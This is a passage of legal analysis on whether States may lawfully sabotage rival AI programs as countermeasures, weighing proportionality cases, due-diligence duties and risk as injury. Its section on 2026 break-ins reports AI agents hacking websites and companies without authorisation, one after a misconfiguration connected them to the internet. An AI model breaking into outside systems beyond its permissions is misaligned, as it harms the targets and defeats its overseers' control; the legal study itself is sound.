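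If a rival disabled a State's datacenter, that State would cite this judgment first. It could admit to a serious breach of an AI treaty and still argue that it kept its basic rights, including sovereignty over its infrastructure. The judgment's mention of continuing effects would also help its case, particularly if the sabotage had destroyed a trained model instead of pausing it.

The acting State would reply that the Court's reasoning about a shared river does not extend to a datacenter. Hungary had a right to part of the Danube under general law, apart from the treaty it had broken, and the Court's reasoning depended on the equality of States that share a watercourse. No comparable rule gives every State an equitable share of computing power. This distinction is fair, but it may not help the acting State much, because the target is complaining about property on its own territory, and it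 would be strange if a State had weaker protection there than in a river it shares with its neighbour. The distinction also would not apply if the sabotage damaged something both States use, such as an undersea cable.

The Court held that Czechoslovakia was entitled to proceed to Variant C in November 1991 and committed a wrong only when it put the scheme into operation. An alarmed State could use this holding to defend developing sabotage tools on its own computers. Planting them in a rival's network would be harder to defend, because Czechoslovakia had prepared its dam on its own territory. The distinction between preparing an act and carrying it out could also help a rival that is still only preparing to do something dangerous.

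### Vereshchetin's dissent: comparing like with like

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin* (1997) contains the fullest attempt at the comparison. Vereshchetin thought Variant C was a lawful countermeasure and that the Court should have compared the effects of the breach with those of the response separately for money, the environment and the use of shared water. He would have confined the comparison to the period from November 1991 to October 1992, because Hungary could have limited its later losses by returning to the treaty.

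Vereshchetin thought the financial comparison favoured Czechoslovakia. According to Slovakia, Czechoslovakia had spent US$2.3 billion on the project by May 1989 and had finished 90 per cent of its share when Hungary abandoned the work. Hungary gave no figure for its actual material losses from Variant C and asked for unspecified compensation for possible future damage. On the environment, Vereshchetin noted that Variant C used a smaller reservoir than the original plan, and that leaving the canal empty and the structures idle would also have been dangerous.

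He had more difficulty defending the diversion of the water, because Czechoslovakia had taken what the two States were supposed to share. He answered that Hungary had chosen not to use its rights under the treaty, so Czechoslovakia could take the agreed amount for the time being. He thought that even if Czechoslovakia should have left more water in the old riverbed, this was only one aspect of proportionality and could not make the whole scheme unlawful. The majority clearly gave that aspect much more weight than he did.

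His treatment of Hungary's future losses bears directly on AI. He wrote that "uncertain long-term economic losses", and even more so "the mere potential risk" of them, were not commensurable with a real and imminent threat of having to write off such a large investment. He was discussing the harm done by the countermeasure, not the injury that provoked it. But if the principle is sound, there is no obvious reason why it should not apply to the injury as well.

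Vereshchetin's reasoning would usually favour the target in an AI case, because the ruined datacenter is a real loss with a price, while the catastrophe is only a risk. The alarmed State could answer that he was writing about economic losses and would not necessarily have dismissed a risk to millions of lives. It could also point out that he counted a loss that had not yet fully occurred. Czechoslovakia had already spent the money, but it would lose the value of the works only if the project stayed abandoned. However, he counted that loss because it was imminent and would follow inevitably from what Hungary had done, and few predictions about advanced AI are that certain.

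The method would also disadvantage the alarmed State. A tribunal that compares like with like would weigh withheld safety reports against lost information, and disabled computers against physical or economic damage. The rival's treaty breach may have caused no physical or economic damage. Vereshchetin began, however, by saying that one should weigh the importance of the rules each side had broken as well as the concrete effects. An alarmed State would insist on weighing the importance of the rules, because the purpose of an AI safety treaty could count heavily there.

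### Archer Daniels Midland: milder measures

Whether the State had a less harmful option did not decide any of the three cases, but it became the central point in *Archer Daniels Midland v Mexico*, the 2007 investment case about Mexico's tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar. Mexico said the tax was meant to make the United States comply with the agricultural and dispute settlement chapters of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The tax failed because Mexico could have pursued this aim without impairing the protection it owed to foreign investors.

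As the United Nations summary presents it, the tribunal concluded that the measure was disproportionate because alternatives existed, and this finding did not depend on how much the American conduct had harmed Mexico. The wording of Article 51 suggests that a countermeasure that does less harm than the original wrong is not disproportionate just because a gentler one was available. A tribunal that followed *Archer Daniels Midland* closely might disagree.

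The target of AI sabotage would ask why the acting State had not tried something milder, such as withholding its own test results, suspending trade benefits or cutting off chip supplies. The case would help the target most if the sabotage also harmed people with rights of their own, such as foreign companies renting space in the datacenter. If the acting State showed that every milder option would have failed, the case would weaken its position less, but it would still have to show that its response was commensurate with the injury.

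It could borrow some arguments from Vereshchetin, who had faced the same objection ten years earlier. He thought that requiring a measure to be the only one available confused countermeasures with the plea of necessity. If the Court wanted to apply that requirement anyway, he thought it should have identified an effective alternative, and he could find none. Czechoslovakia could have terminated the treaty, but this would have given Hungary what it wanted. The treaty's dispute procedure referred disputes back to the two governments, which had already failed to agree. Bringing a case to the Court was not realistic either, since more than four years passed between the application and the hearings.

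These points apply fairly well to AI. Ending a safety treaty because a rival has broken it would only free the rival from its obligations, and a government that expects a decisive breakthrough within months cannot wait four years for a hearing. But the majority did not accept that the lack of a good alternative made the diversion lawful, so an injured State may have no proportionate measure that works.

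### Principle on one side, rights on the other

Air Services and Gabčíkovo both reject a purely financial comparison, but with opposite results. In Air Services, the tribunal gave a small commercial injury more weight because it raised a question of principle, and upheld the response. In Gabčíkovo, the Court gave more weight to the response because it affected the wrongdoer's right to a shared river. It rejected the response even though the breach had wrecked a joint project worth billions. Vereshchetin invoked the principle that States must keep their treaties in Czechoslovakia's favour, but did not persuade the majority.

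One way to reconcile the decisions is to look at what the responding State took. The United States planned to withhold landing rights because France was withholding landing rights, and the tribunal said that this restored "in a negative way the symmetry of the initial positions". Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube, taking physical control of a resource that partly belonged to Hungary. On this reading, the principle at stake can justify a somewhat larger response of a similar kind, but it does not easily justify taking away a right that the other State holds independently of the broken agreement. Withholding AI safety data from a State that withheld its own would resemble the American ban, while disabling a datacenter would be more like the diversion of the Danube.

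A tribunal could reject this interpretation. Neither case required weighing an exceptionally important principle against an exceptionally important right, as a tribunal would have to if a State broke a treaty meant to prevent human extinction and another State sabotaged its main AI laboratory in response. Air Services sets no limit on how much the principle at stake can add to the seriousness of an injury, and Gabčíkovo does not indicate that a sufficiently serious breach would have outweighed Hungary's right to its share of the river.

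In each case, the conduct that provoked the response had already taken place. Schultze-Jena was dead, Pan Am's plane had turned back, Hungary had stopped building, and Mexico was complaining about existing American policies. The judges and arbitrators could ask whether that conduct was wrongful without predicting what the other State would do next.

The judges and arbitrators did consider the future to some extent. The Air Services tribunal compared Pan Am's losses with those that the French airlines "would have suffered" from a ban that never began. Vereshchetin counted the investment that Czechoslovakia was about to lose, and the Naulilaa arbitrators asked what the Germans should have expected to happen after their attacks. But they were all estimating the consequences of a known act or a fully specified order. A State that fears a catastrophe and can prove a treaty breach may be able to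 present the catastrophe as a consequence of that breach, which would bring its case a little closer to these examples. None of them supports a State that is responding to a breach it expects next year.

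## Whether a rival AI program has committed a wrong at all

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury from an internationally wrongful act. If a rival has broken no obligation, there is no such injury to measure the response against. Sabotaging the rival's AI program is then an ordinary breach of whatever obligation the acting State owed the rival, and it does not qualify as a countermeasure even if the sabotage was mild or the danger was great.

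To justify countermeasures against a rival's AI program, a State has to name an obligation that the rival owes it and show that the rival has already breached it. People who fear such a program tend to argue about how dangerous it is, but that does not determine whether it is lawful.

### The wrong has to come first

A State that acts on a mistaken belief bears the risk of the mistake, because whether a measure meets the conditions is "an objective question", as the Cyber Law Toolkit's page *Countermeasures* puts it.

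Some governments have used softer language. Canada says that a State should have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the accused State was responsible, and the Czech Republic wants the injured State to make a reasonable assessment. Both were explaining how much evidence a State needs before it acts and how much it must disclose. Neither says that a reasonable mistake excuses the response. Norway advises a State that doubts whether it can attribute a cyber operation to consider retorsion instead, which carries no risk of legal responsibility. The same advice would suit a State that distrusts a rival's laboratory but cannot say which rule the rival has broken.

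The Articles do not allow anticipatory countermeasures, which respond to a wrongful act that the other State has not yet committed. Article 49 allows countermeasures only against a State "which is responsible for an internationally wrongful act", and only to make it stop the wrong or repair the damage. A State that has done nothing wrong has nothing to stop or repair, so it cannot end the pressure by complying. The rule also has a practical purpose. In an AI race, each side expects the worst of the other, so if a prediction justified countermeasures, both could lawfully sabotage each other at the same time.

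In its 2024 paper, Austria rules out both planting "logic bombs" in advance and exploiting weaknesses in foreign networks as a preventive measure. Under the strategy of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a government that wants to disable a well-guarded cluster at short notice will probably want hidden access beforehand. On Austria's view, it could not defend gaining that access as a countermeasure, even if the rival later broke a treaty. A government that follows Corn and Jensen might reply that a dormant implant breaks no rule, so it does not need to be justified as a countermeasure.

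Denmark's view that a State need not suffer actual harm before it responds does not help here, because in Denmark's example the attacker has already acted, even though the attack failed.

A State has its best argument for responding early when a rival's operations are linked. Under Article 14 a breach can continue for as long as the conduct does, and under Article 15 a series of acts can form one composite breach. Suppose a rival's intelligence service unlawfully breaks into a State's power companies every few weeks. After the third intrusion, the State could argue that it faces a single campaign, and disable the servers that the rival has set up for the fourth. Although this would prevent a future intrusion, it would respond to a wrong already under way. The argument weakens if months pass without an intrusion, or if the operations have little in common.

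A State cannot treat a rival's steady progress towards superintelligence as a composite wrongful act merely because no single training run seems to justify a response. The Commission's commentary on Article 15 limits composite acts to obligations that concern a whole pattern of conduct, such as the prohibitions of genocide and apartheid. A series of lawful training runs is therefore not wrongful unless some rule, perhaps in a future treaty, forbids the total. Even then, the breach occurs only when the rival takes the step that crosses the limit, although it then counts as having begun with the first step in the series.

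### An AI program as force or intervention

Corn and Jensen asked whether China's AI program was itself a wrong, as well as whether the United States could sabotage it. In the Lieber Institute summary of their 2024 chapter, they conclude that Chinese AI development is "extremely unlikely" to be a use of force against the United States or an imminent armed attack, and that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either. If it were, the United States could perhaps respond with countermeasures.

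An intervention is prohibited only if it coerces another State in its own affairs, such as its choice of government. Corn and Jensen apply this rule to American sabotage by asking whether the United States would be trying to dictate China's actions or take away a protected prerogative. China's own program is fairly clearly not coercive by the same test. A country that trains a powerful model may push its neighbours into spending more on defence, but it does not dictate their choices. It would be coercing them if it later threatened to shut down their power grids unless they changed their governments. The wrong would then be the threat, and an alarmed State would say that by then it is far too late to act.

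International law does not generally treat the acquisition of power as a wrong. In its 1986 judgment on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that no rules limit a State's level of armaments except those it has accepted. If States may build as many missiles as their treaties allow, it is hard to see why they may not build a very capable AI system. Corn and Jensen were considering AI as part of ordinary economic and military competition, but this reasoning seems to hold even for a superintelligence that its owner could perhaps use to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. Fear of domination therefore gives a State no basis for countermeasures until the rival uses its advantage unlawfully, threatens to do so, or breaks a specific promise.

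The alarmed State might find a different wrong in the program's history. If the rival stole model designs by hacking companies, and the hacking broke an international obligation, the victim could respond to that. But the injury would be the theft, and the victim could not count its fear of superintelligence as part of that injury merely because the rival's laboratory had benefited from the stolen designs.

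### A duty to regulate dangerous AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that States already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They accept that existing AI laws and treaties do not deal with this danger directly, but derive the duty from the precautionary principle and the human right to life.

Under the precautionary principle, States should not postpone measures to prevent serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is uncertain. Its best-known formulation, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that it has since become a general principle of law and now also covers public health and hazardous technology. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, but think the disagreement makes precaution more appropriate, because conclusive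 proof might come too late to act on.

For the right to life, Druzin and colleagues rely partly on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. The Committee says that States must act against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that they can violate the right even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to license and supervise dangerous activities such as rubbish tips and reservoirs near people's homes. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments must also license and supervise AI developers. Human rights law does not bind private companies directly, so the duty falls on the State where they operate, and it extends to threats to people abroad.

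If Druzin and colleagues are right, a government that lets its laboratories race ahead without supervision may already be in breach before any accident happens. An alarmed State would then have the prior wrong it needs to justify countermeasures. But several steps in the argument are uncertain, and Druzin and colleagues cite some of the contrary authority themselves. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar they cite, concluded in 2007 that the precautionary principle in general international law applies only to the environment. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body thought that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law.

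Another dispute is whether precaution obliges States to act or merely permits them to. The trade cases that Druzin and colleagues cite mostly support the permissive reading, since they concern governments that wanted to restrict asbestos or hormone-treated meat in their own markets. A rule that lets a State take precautions at home does not imply that a less careful neighbour has broken the law, much less that the first State may sabotage the second.

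Druzin and colleagues discuss a much stronger version of the precautionary principle, under which developers would have to prove that their systems are safe. An alarmed State would like this version best, because the State would no longer have to prove the danger. Druzin and colleagues admit that this version lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice said in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

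The human rights cases offer limited help when the harm is only forecast. The European Court held the governments responsible after methane had exploded at the rubbish tip and water from the reservoir had flooded people's homes. The Human Rights Committee considered a more distant danger when Torres Strait islanders complained about Australia's response to rising seas, which threatened them over the following 10 to 15 years, but it did not find that Australia had violated their right to life. Scientists also understand methane and sea levels far better than they understand how unbuilt AI systems would behave.

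If current AI regulation generally falls short of this duty, as Druzin and colleagues believe, the acting State is probably in breach too. Its own breach would not necessarily prevent it from taking countermeasures, but the rival could accuse it of the same wrong and sabotage its laboratories in return.

### Preventing harm across borders

The duty to prevent serious harm to other States is a better-established candidate. It goes back to the 1941 Trail Smelter arbitration, which held Canada responsible for fumes that drifted into the United States, and the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The International Court of Justice described the modern environmental duty in detail in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which does not bind States but carries great authority.

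The Court said that a State must act with due diligence. It must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it does not have to succeed. This includes passing laws, enforcing them against public bodies and private companies, and seeking the scientific information needed to judge the danger. A State must also assess the risks of certain activities in advance, and sometimes notify and consult the countries those activities might affect.

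The Court requires more care from a State as the probability or severity of the harm rises. It also endorsed the view of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a State fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". Whether a significant risk exists is an objective question.

These rules would suit AI fairly well. A government would have to know which dangerous systems its laboratories were training, order safety tests, require secure containment, and warn other countries when a training run might endanger them. Even a small chance of an extremely severe outcome could require considerable care. A rival that deliberately avoided learning what its laboratories were doing would struggle to show that it had met these duties.

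But the Court was discussing environmental harm, which an escaped AI system that emptied bank accounts or disabled hospital computers would not obviously cause. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, points out that the principle behind the duty is wider, as the Corfu Channel judgment confirms. In that case, which concerned mines rather than pollution, the Court held in 1949 that a State must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other States. This could cover a datacenter from which an AI system attacks foreign networks.

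The 1949 rule applies only when a State knows that its territory is being used for acts that violate another State's rights. The Court found that Albania must have known about mines that were already in the water. A government that has read alarming papers about possible future systems knows much less. Losing a technological race does not violate a State's rights. The duty might therefore cover an AI system that escapes control, but not one that obeys its owner and makes that owner the dominant power.

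In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to call the risk "indisputably established", but nobody can say the same of extinction caused by AI. The precautionary part of the duty is meant for uncertain risks, but the Court applied it within environmental law. A State invoking the duty against a rival's AI program would therefore have to extend it both to a new field and to a far more contested danger. A system that might help someone release a dangerous pathogen would be an easier case, because the harm would spread through the natural environment and scientists already know a good deal about epidemics.

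Even a duty that clearly covered AI would not necessarily prohibit a dangerous program. Sulyok writes about solar geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and sets out several readings of the duty of prevention for this technology, which has hardly left the laboratory. The strictest would ban it for as long as nobody can rule out serious cross-border harm. A more lenient reading would allow it with safeguards such as impact assessments and disclosure, and the weakest would mainly require States to limit and repair the side effects. Sulyok argues against the weakest reading and thinks there are strong arguments for the ban. For AI, only the strictest reading would make training a powerful system wrongful in itself. On the more lenient reading, the rival's wrong would be its lack of safeguards, which it could correct without giving up the system.

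An alarmed State must also show that it is the injured State. The international lawyer Jutta Brunnée notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that the Court regarded customary climate obligations as owed to all States, so any State can demand compliance. Demanding compliance is much less controversial than taking countermeasures on everyone's behalf. Austria would allow such countermeasures when a State violates an obligation owed to the whole international community, but adds that proportionality sets "significant limitations". Canada sees too little State practice to accept them, and France has rejected them for cyberattacks. A risk of human extinction threatens every country, so before anything happens it may be difficult for one State to say that it has suffered more than the rest.

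### When a duty of prevention is breached

Even if a rival owes others a duty to prevent AI disasters and is doing nothing about it, it may not have committed a wrong. Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a State breaches an obligation to prevent a given event "when the event occurs", so carelessness alone does not complete the breach before then.

The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case over genocide during the Bosnian war. The Court held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it. Under the ruling, a State must act as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But it breaches the duty only once genocide begins, so a State that did nothing is not responsible if no genocide occurs.

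This rule is sensible for deciding who should answer for an atrocity, but it is almost useless to a State that wants to use countermeasures to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the breach that would entitle the State to respond would be the catastrophe itself. The State might have a brief opportunity to act, but only if the system escaped and did limited damage first.

The rule also applies beyond genocide. The Commission's commentary on Article 14 uses the pollution in the Trail Smelter case as an example of a breach that lasted as long as the fumes continued. The environmental duty in the climate opinion originated in that arbitration, which suggests that the duty might work the same way.

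Brunnée reads the opinion differently. She accepts that earlier judgments on pulp mills and on disputes along the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua seemed to require actual harm. But she argues that harm was never part of the obligation, which is about managing risk, and that the Court has now made this explicit. The Court said that a failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate may be a wrongful act, and that responsibility in general does not depend on harm. On her reading, a State that takes too little care would be in breach immediately. It would have to change its conduct, but would owe compensation only if damage followed.

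Her reading is attractive, since it would be strange if nobody could enforce a duty of prevention until prevention had failed. However, the International Court of Justice did not go quite as far as she suggests. Its climate opinion said that States are subject to the duty before any harm occurs, but its 2007 judgment said the same and still placed the breach later. The climate opinion cites that judgment for the standard of care and does not discuss its holding on timing. Some States had relied on the rules on continuing and composite acts to determine when a climate breach occurs, but the Court declined to decide the point because it would have had to assess particular cases. It had also found that emissions were already causing significant harm, so it did not need to decide what happens when the harm is entirely in the future.

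Sulyok reported two months before the opinion that no international judgment had found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty where no material harm had occurred. She thinks such a breach is possible, and the opinion makes it easier to argue. But the Court did not find that any particular State had breached the duty, so a government that sabotaged an AI program on this basis would be relying on a finding that no court has made.

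An injured State would be safer relying on duties to do something specific. If a State must carry out a risk assessment before an activity starts, it breaches that duty by starting without one, whether or not harm follows. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road along the San Juan River before building it, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. The same reasoning applies to duties to notify neighbours and supervise private companies. Article 14(3) does not delay these breaches, because the State has already failed to do what the obligation requires.

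An AI program could breach duties like these well before a disaster, provided that the duties apply to AI. A rival might train a large system without any safety assessment, or refuse to answer questions about a training run that could endanger its neighbours. Such breaches are the most realistic basis for a countermeasure against a dangerous program. But the rival can cure them as easily as a missed registration, by carrying out the assessment or sending the notice, and then resume training. It is also hard to judge how serious such a breach is when nobody has suffered damage.

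### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents have already caused some harm. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists several incidents. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board for other agents. In July, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude models had hacked three companies, and in September it reported a fourth incident. Later that month, the BBC reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. IBA Global Insight's *AI accountability* adds Meta to the companies whose models inadvertently hacked others during tests.

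The harm in these events has already happened and investigators can examine the records, so the problem is attribution rather than timing. OpenAI is a private company, and its conduct is not automatically attributable to the United States. A State is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its army and intelligence services, and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it as its own. Van Benthem notes that the incidents so far have been between companies, or between companies and governments, rather than between States.

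Attribution would be easiest for a system that a State runs itself. Van Benthem imagines a government that uses an AI model to defend its networks, and the model attacks another country without the operators' knowledge. The government could hardly escape responsibility by saying that its software, not its officials, chose the target. Van Benthem also asks whether the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent, which may determine whether the attack violates it. There is still debate about whether sovereignty is a binding rule of its own in cyberspace.

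For private laboratories, the alarmed State would have to argue that the host government failed to supervise them. The International Court of Justice used this approach for companies that emit greenhouse gases. The State is responsible for its own failure to regulate, even if the company's conduct is not attributed to it. If the approach extends to AI, Australia would claim that the United States knew, or should have known, that laboratories on its territory were testing agents that could break out, and that it did not take reasonable steps to stop them. Australia would not claim that the United States itself hacked its website.

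That claim would be stronger for the September incident than for the one in the spring. Before the first disclosures, the United States could say that the danger was speculative. By September, three large companies had admitted that their models had broken into outside systems. The Court said that due diligence can become more demanding as knowledge develops, so a government cannot keep treating each new break-in as a surprise. Some of the causes were also ordinary mistakes. According to Anthropic's assessment in September 2026, it had told its models that they were in a simulation, while a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. An inspector could check for that kind of mistake without being able to predict superintelligence.

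None of this automatically makes the United States responsible. Due diligence requires reasonable effort, and an agent can escape despite proper supervision. American authorities' conduct before the incident would matter most, but their later conduct would bear on whether any breach was continuing. An American regulator might sue a laboratory over a break-in, alleging that better safeguards would have prevented it. A foreign government could cite that allegation as evidence of poor supervision, while the United States could cite the lawsuit as proof that it enforces the law against its laboratories.

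If Australia proved a failure to supervise, it could call on the United States to regulate the testing of AI agents and, if that failed, consider countermeasures. But the injury it could prove would be a break-in at one government website. Disabling an American laboratory's main cluster would be very hard to call commensurate with that injury, unless Australia could also count the larger danger the break-in had exposed it to.

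## Whether exposure to risk counts as injury

Suppose that a State does owe its neighbours a duty of care over AI and has breached it by letting a laboratory start training a dangerous system without the required safety assessment. The training continues, but nothing has escaped and nobody is hurt. A neighbour that wants to take countermeasures can prove a wrong. But Article 51 ties the size of its response to the injury suffered, and the neighbour has so far suffered only exposure to a danger it never agreed to.

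### Injury without damage

Under Article 31(2), injury "includes any damage, whether material or moral", that the wrongful act causes. In its final commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) explains that material damage is harm that can be valued in money, while moral damage includes pain, bereavement and personal affront. The Commission wanted a broad definition that still excluded the "merely abstract concerns" of a State that the breach does not affect individually.

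A danger can cause material damage before any disaster happens. If the neighbour pays to disconnect its hospitals from the internet because of the untested system, it can probably claim the cost, since the Commission expects even an innocent victim to take reasonable steps to limit its losses. But that cost would be tiny compared with the catastrophe the neighbour fears, and could justify only a small response.

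The Commission did not make damage a general condition of responsibility, and its reasons help a State that fears future harm. Its examples are fishing in the closed season, exceeding an emissions limit and taking too much water from a river. The harm from any one of these breaches may be "distant, contingent or uncertain", yet States may still want firm commitments that apply immediately. A closed season would do little to protect fish if a State could complain only after the fish had disappeared.

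Some lawyers go further and hold that every breach causes a "legal injury" to the State to which the obligation was owed, because it denies that State something it had a right to. The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990 lends the idea some support. French agents had sunk a Greenpeace ship in Auckland, and France later agreed to keep two of the agents on a Pacific island for three years, but let them leave early. New Zealand lost no money as a result, but the tribunal still found damage "of a moral, political and legal nature" because France had affronted New Zealand's dignity.

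The French jurist Stern, in *Obligation to Make Reparation*, would have preferred the Commission to openly adopt the theory of legal injury. She finds no real difference between "injury" and "damage" in the final text, and the drafting history does little to clarify the two terms. Some members of the drafting committee thought the terms differed but could not agree how. The committee also said that moral damage could include what "some might call 'legal injury'", so it is unclear whether the Articles include the theory.

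Judging whether a countermeasure is proportionate seems to require counting something like legal injury, not just damage. The Commission treats every party to a disarmament treaty as injured by a sufficiently serious breach, even though "none may have suffered quantifiable damage", and injured States may take countermeasures. If Article 51 counted only proven damage, no countermeasure by those States could be proportionate, even though they have the right to take countermeasures.

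The injury from a bare breach must therefore be greater than zero, but the theory does not determine how much greater. Under this theory, a State that never receives a promised safety report suffers the same legal injury whether the system plays chess or designs pathogens. The State needs a further argument to count the danger as part of its injury.

### Reasons to count the danger

If someone secretly stores explosives in the cellar of a block of flats, the other residents have lost some of their safety before anything explodes, and most of them would pay a good deal to get it back. A duty of care exists to prevent this kind of exposure. The Commission accepts that under some rules "what matters is the failure to take necessary precautions", even if no harm follows. If the duty forbids exposing others to danger, it seems natural to count the exposure itself as the injury, and a worse danger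 as a greater injury.

A more cautious version of the argument counts the danger toward the gravity of the wrongful act rather than toward the injury. Failing to assess a system that could help someone start a pandemic is a graver breach than failing to assess a translation tool. This version fits the text of Article 51 better. But gravity only adjusts the comparison with the injury, so the danger may justify a firmer response to a missing assessment, though not one commensurate with a pandemic.

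The alarmed State can also argue that waiting would make its remedy useless. The Permanent Court of International Justice said in its 1928 judgment on a factory at Chorzów in Poland that reparation should "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". After a global catastrophe nobody could do that, and there might be no survivors to claim reparation. Requiring the State to wait would therefore be perverse, because it could respond firmly to every breach except those that might kill everybody.

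The Commission accepted a modest form of this reasoning in Article 52(2). An injured State may take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights before giving notice, because a wrongdoer with advance warning could move its money out of reach. Urgency excuses only the lack of notice and of an offer to negotiate. The response must still be proportionate, and the Commission's examples, such as freezing assets, are temporary. The argument from uselessness also shows that States need some protection against catastrophic risk, but not that countermeasures must provide it.

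### Reasons to leave it out

Article 51 refers to injury "suffered", so something must already have happened to the State that responds. Exposure to risk fits this wording because the exposure has already happened. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) also uses the phrase "non-material injury suffered" for Nicaragua's violation of Costa Rican territory, so the word does not confine injury to physical or financial loss. It does seem to rule out counting the catastrophe itself, since a State exposed to the risk of a pandemic has not yet suffered the pandemic.

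The target can also rely on the rule against remote damage. The Commission quotes the arbitrators in the Trail Smelter case, who refused to compensate local businesses for sales they lost because the smelter's fumes had made their customers poorer. The arbitrators found these losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain to be appraised". If those losses were too uncertain, a claim based on an AI catastrophe that nobody can date or describe precisely would be hard to sustain.

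The alarmed State can partly answer the objection that the damage is too remote. The Commission says that remoteness may depend on whether the harm was within the ambit of the breached rule, given the rule's purpose, and a duty to test is meant to prevent catastrophes caused by untested systems. It also matters little that a laboratory, or a thief who stole the model, would be the more direct cause. Albania had to pay for all the damage to the British ships in the Corfu Channel, although it had not laid the mines. That case helps with indirect causation but not with uncertainty about whether the harm will occur, because the mines had already exploded.

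The Trail Smelter arbitrators also addressed future harm. They ordered controls on the smelter to "prevent future significant fumigations in the United States", rather than adding predicted losses to the damages. One could treat AI the same way. The danger would determine what the rival has to change, such as its testing and containment, and the injury so far would determine how much pressure another State may apply.

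In practice, the greatest danger is that a State could justify any countermeasure by predicting a severe enough catastrophe, if it may count the predicted harm in full, however unlikely. The International Law Commission maintains, however, that a State's wrongful act does not entitle others to take whatever countermeasures they choose. Discounting the harm by its probability might restrain a State that fears catastrophe, but only if someone else can check its estimate.

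The most defensible view is probably an intermediate one, in which exposure to risk is a real but non-material injury. The scale of the danger makes the breach graver, but the catastrophe itself does not count as something the State has suffered. On this view, the exposed State may take stronger countermeasures than it could for a minor procedural breach, but much weaker ones than it could after a disaster.

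### The pulp mills and the road

No court has ruled directly on this position. In the two closest cases, the International Court of Justice found that a State had neglected a precaution but had not caused significant harm.

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 2005, Uruguay authorised one of the largest pulp mills in the world on its bank, over strenuous Argentine objections (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). The mill, Orion, began operating in November 2007. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission of such plans. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had issued the initial environmental authorisations for Orion, a second mill and a port terminal without informing the commission.

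In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its substantive duties to protect the river. Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the Orion pulp mill. The Court refused because the treaty entitled Argentina to notice and negotiations but gave it no veto, and Uruguay could have built the mill once the negotiation period ended. The Court held that its declaration of the breach was appropriate satisfaction, the form of reparation for injuries that are hard to value in money. Satisfaction can also consist of an apology or an acknowledgement.

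The 2015 case about Costa Rica's road along the San Juan River is closer to the AI example, because the Court found that the project carried a risk of significant harm to Nicaragua. The road was long and close to the river, clearing trees for it could cause erosion, and two internationally important wetlands were in the area. Costa Rica breached its duty by assessing these risks only after building had begun. The harm turned out to be slight. Expert estimates suggested that the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment.

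Nicaragua had therefore faced a real danger that Costa Rica had failed to assess. If that exposure to risk was an injury, the Court did not think it called for much repair. It granted Nicaragua only a declaration, considered restitution and compensation inappropriate without significant harm, and refused to order Costa Rica to carry out an environmental assessment before future development.

But a declaration does not prove that an injury was trivial. In the joined case about Nicaragua's activities on Costa Rican territory, the Court awarded compensation for material damage but only a declaration for the non-material injury, though few governments would call a foreign military presence on their soil trivial. Other tribunals have more room to distinguish serious cases. *Reparation for Injury* quotes a 1999 judgment in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that money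 may be due even for non-material damage, depending partly on how the State behaved and how the violation occurred. A rival that hid an untested system might therefore owe more than one that filed its assessment late.

Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice’s Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the Pulp Mills judgment's distinction between procedural and substantive duties artificial, and object that it left satisfaction as the only available remedy. Their criticism applies well to AI, because safety assessments and warnings are how States would prevent a disaster. If a court treats these duties as mere procedure, States face few consequences for neglecting prevention.

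### From a declaration to a countermeasure

The Articles allow injured States to take countermeasures over breaches that cause no measurable damage, so the permitted response must go beyond denouncing the other State, which breaks no obligation and is therefore not a countermeasure. Taken literally, the two judgments would leave the injured State with almost no response, because if a declaration fully repairs the injury, a commensurate response might be an equally stern declaration by that State.

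The Court's refusal to order the Orion mill dismantled is better guidance. Argentina had a right to be consulted about the mill, but the Court did not treat the breach of that right as grounds for removing it. The International Law Commission similarly says that restitution for a procedural breach should leave the victim no better off than if the other State had kept its promise. A State whose rival skipped a safety assessment was entitled to the assessment. If it disabled the rival's datacenter, it would take for itself roughly the remedy the Court refused Argentina.

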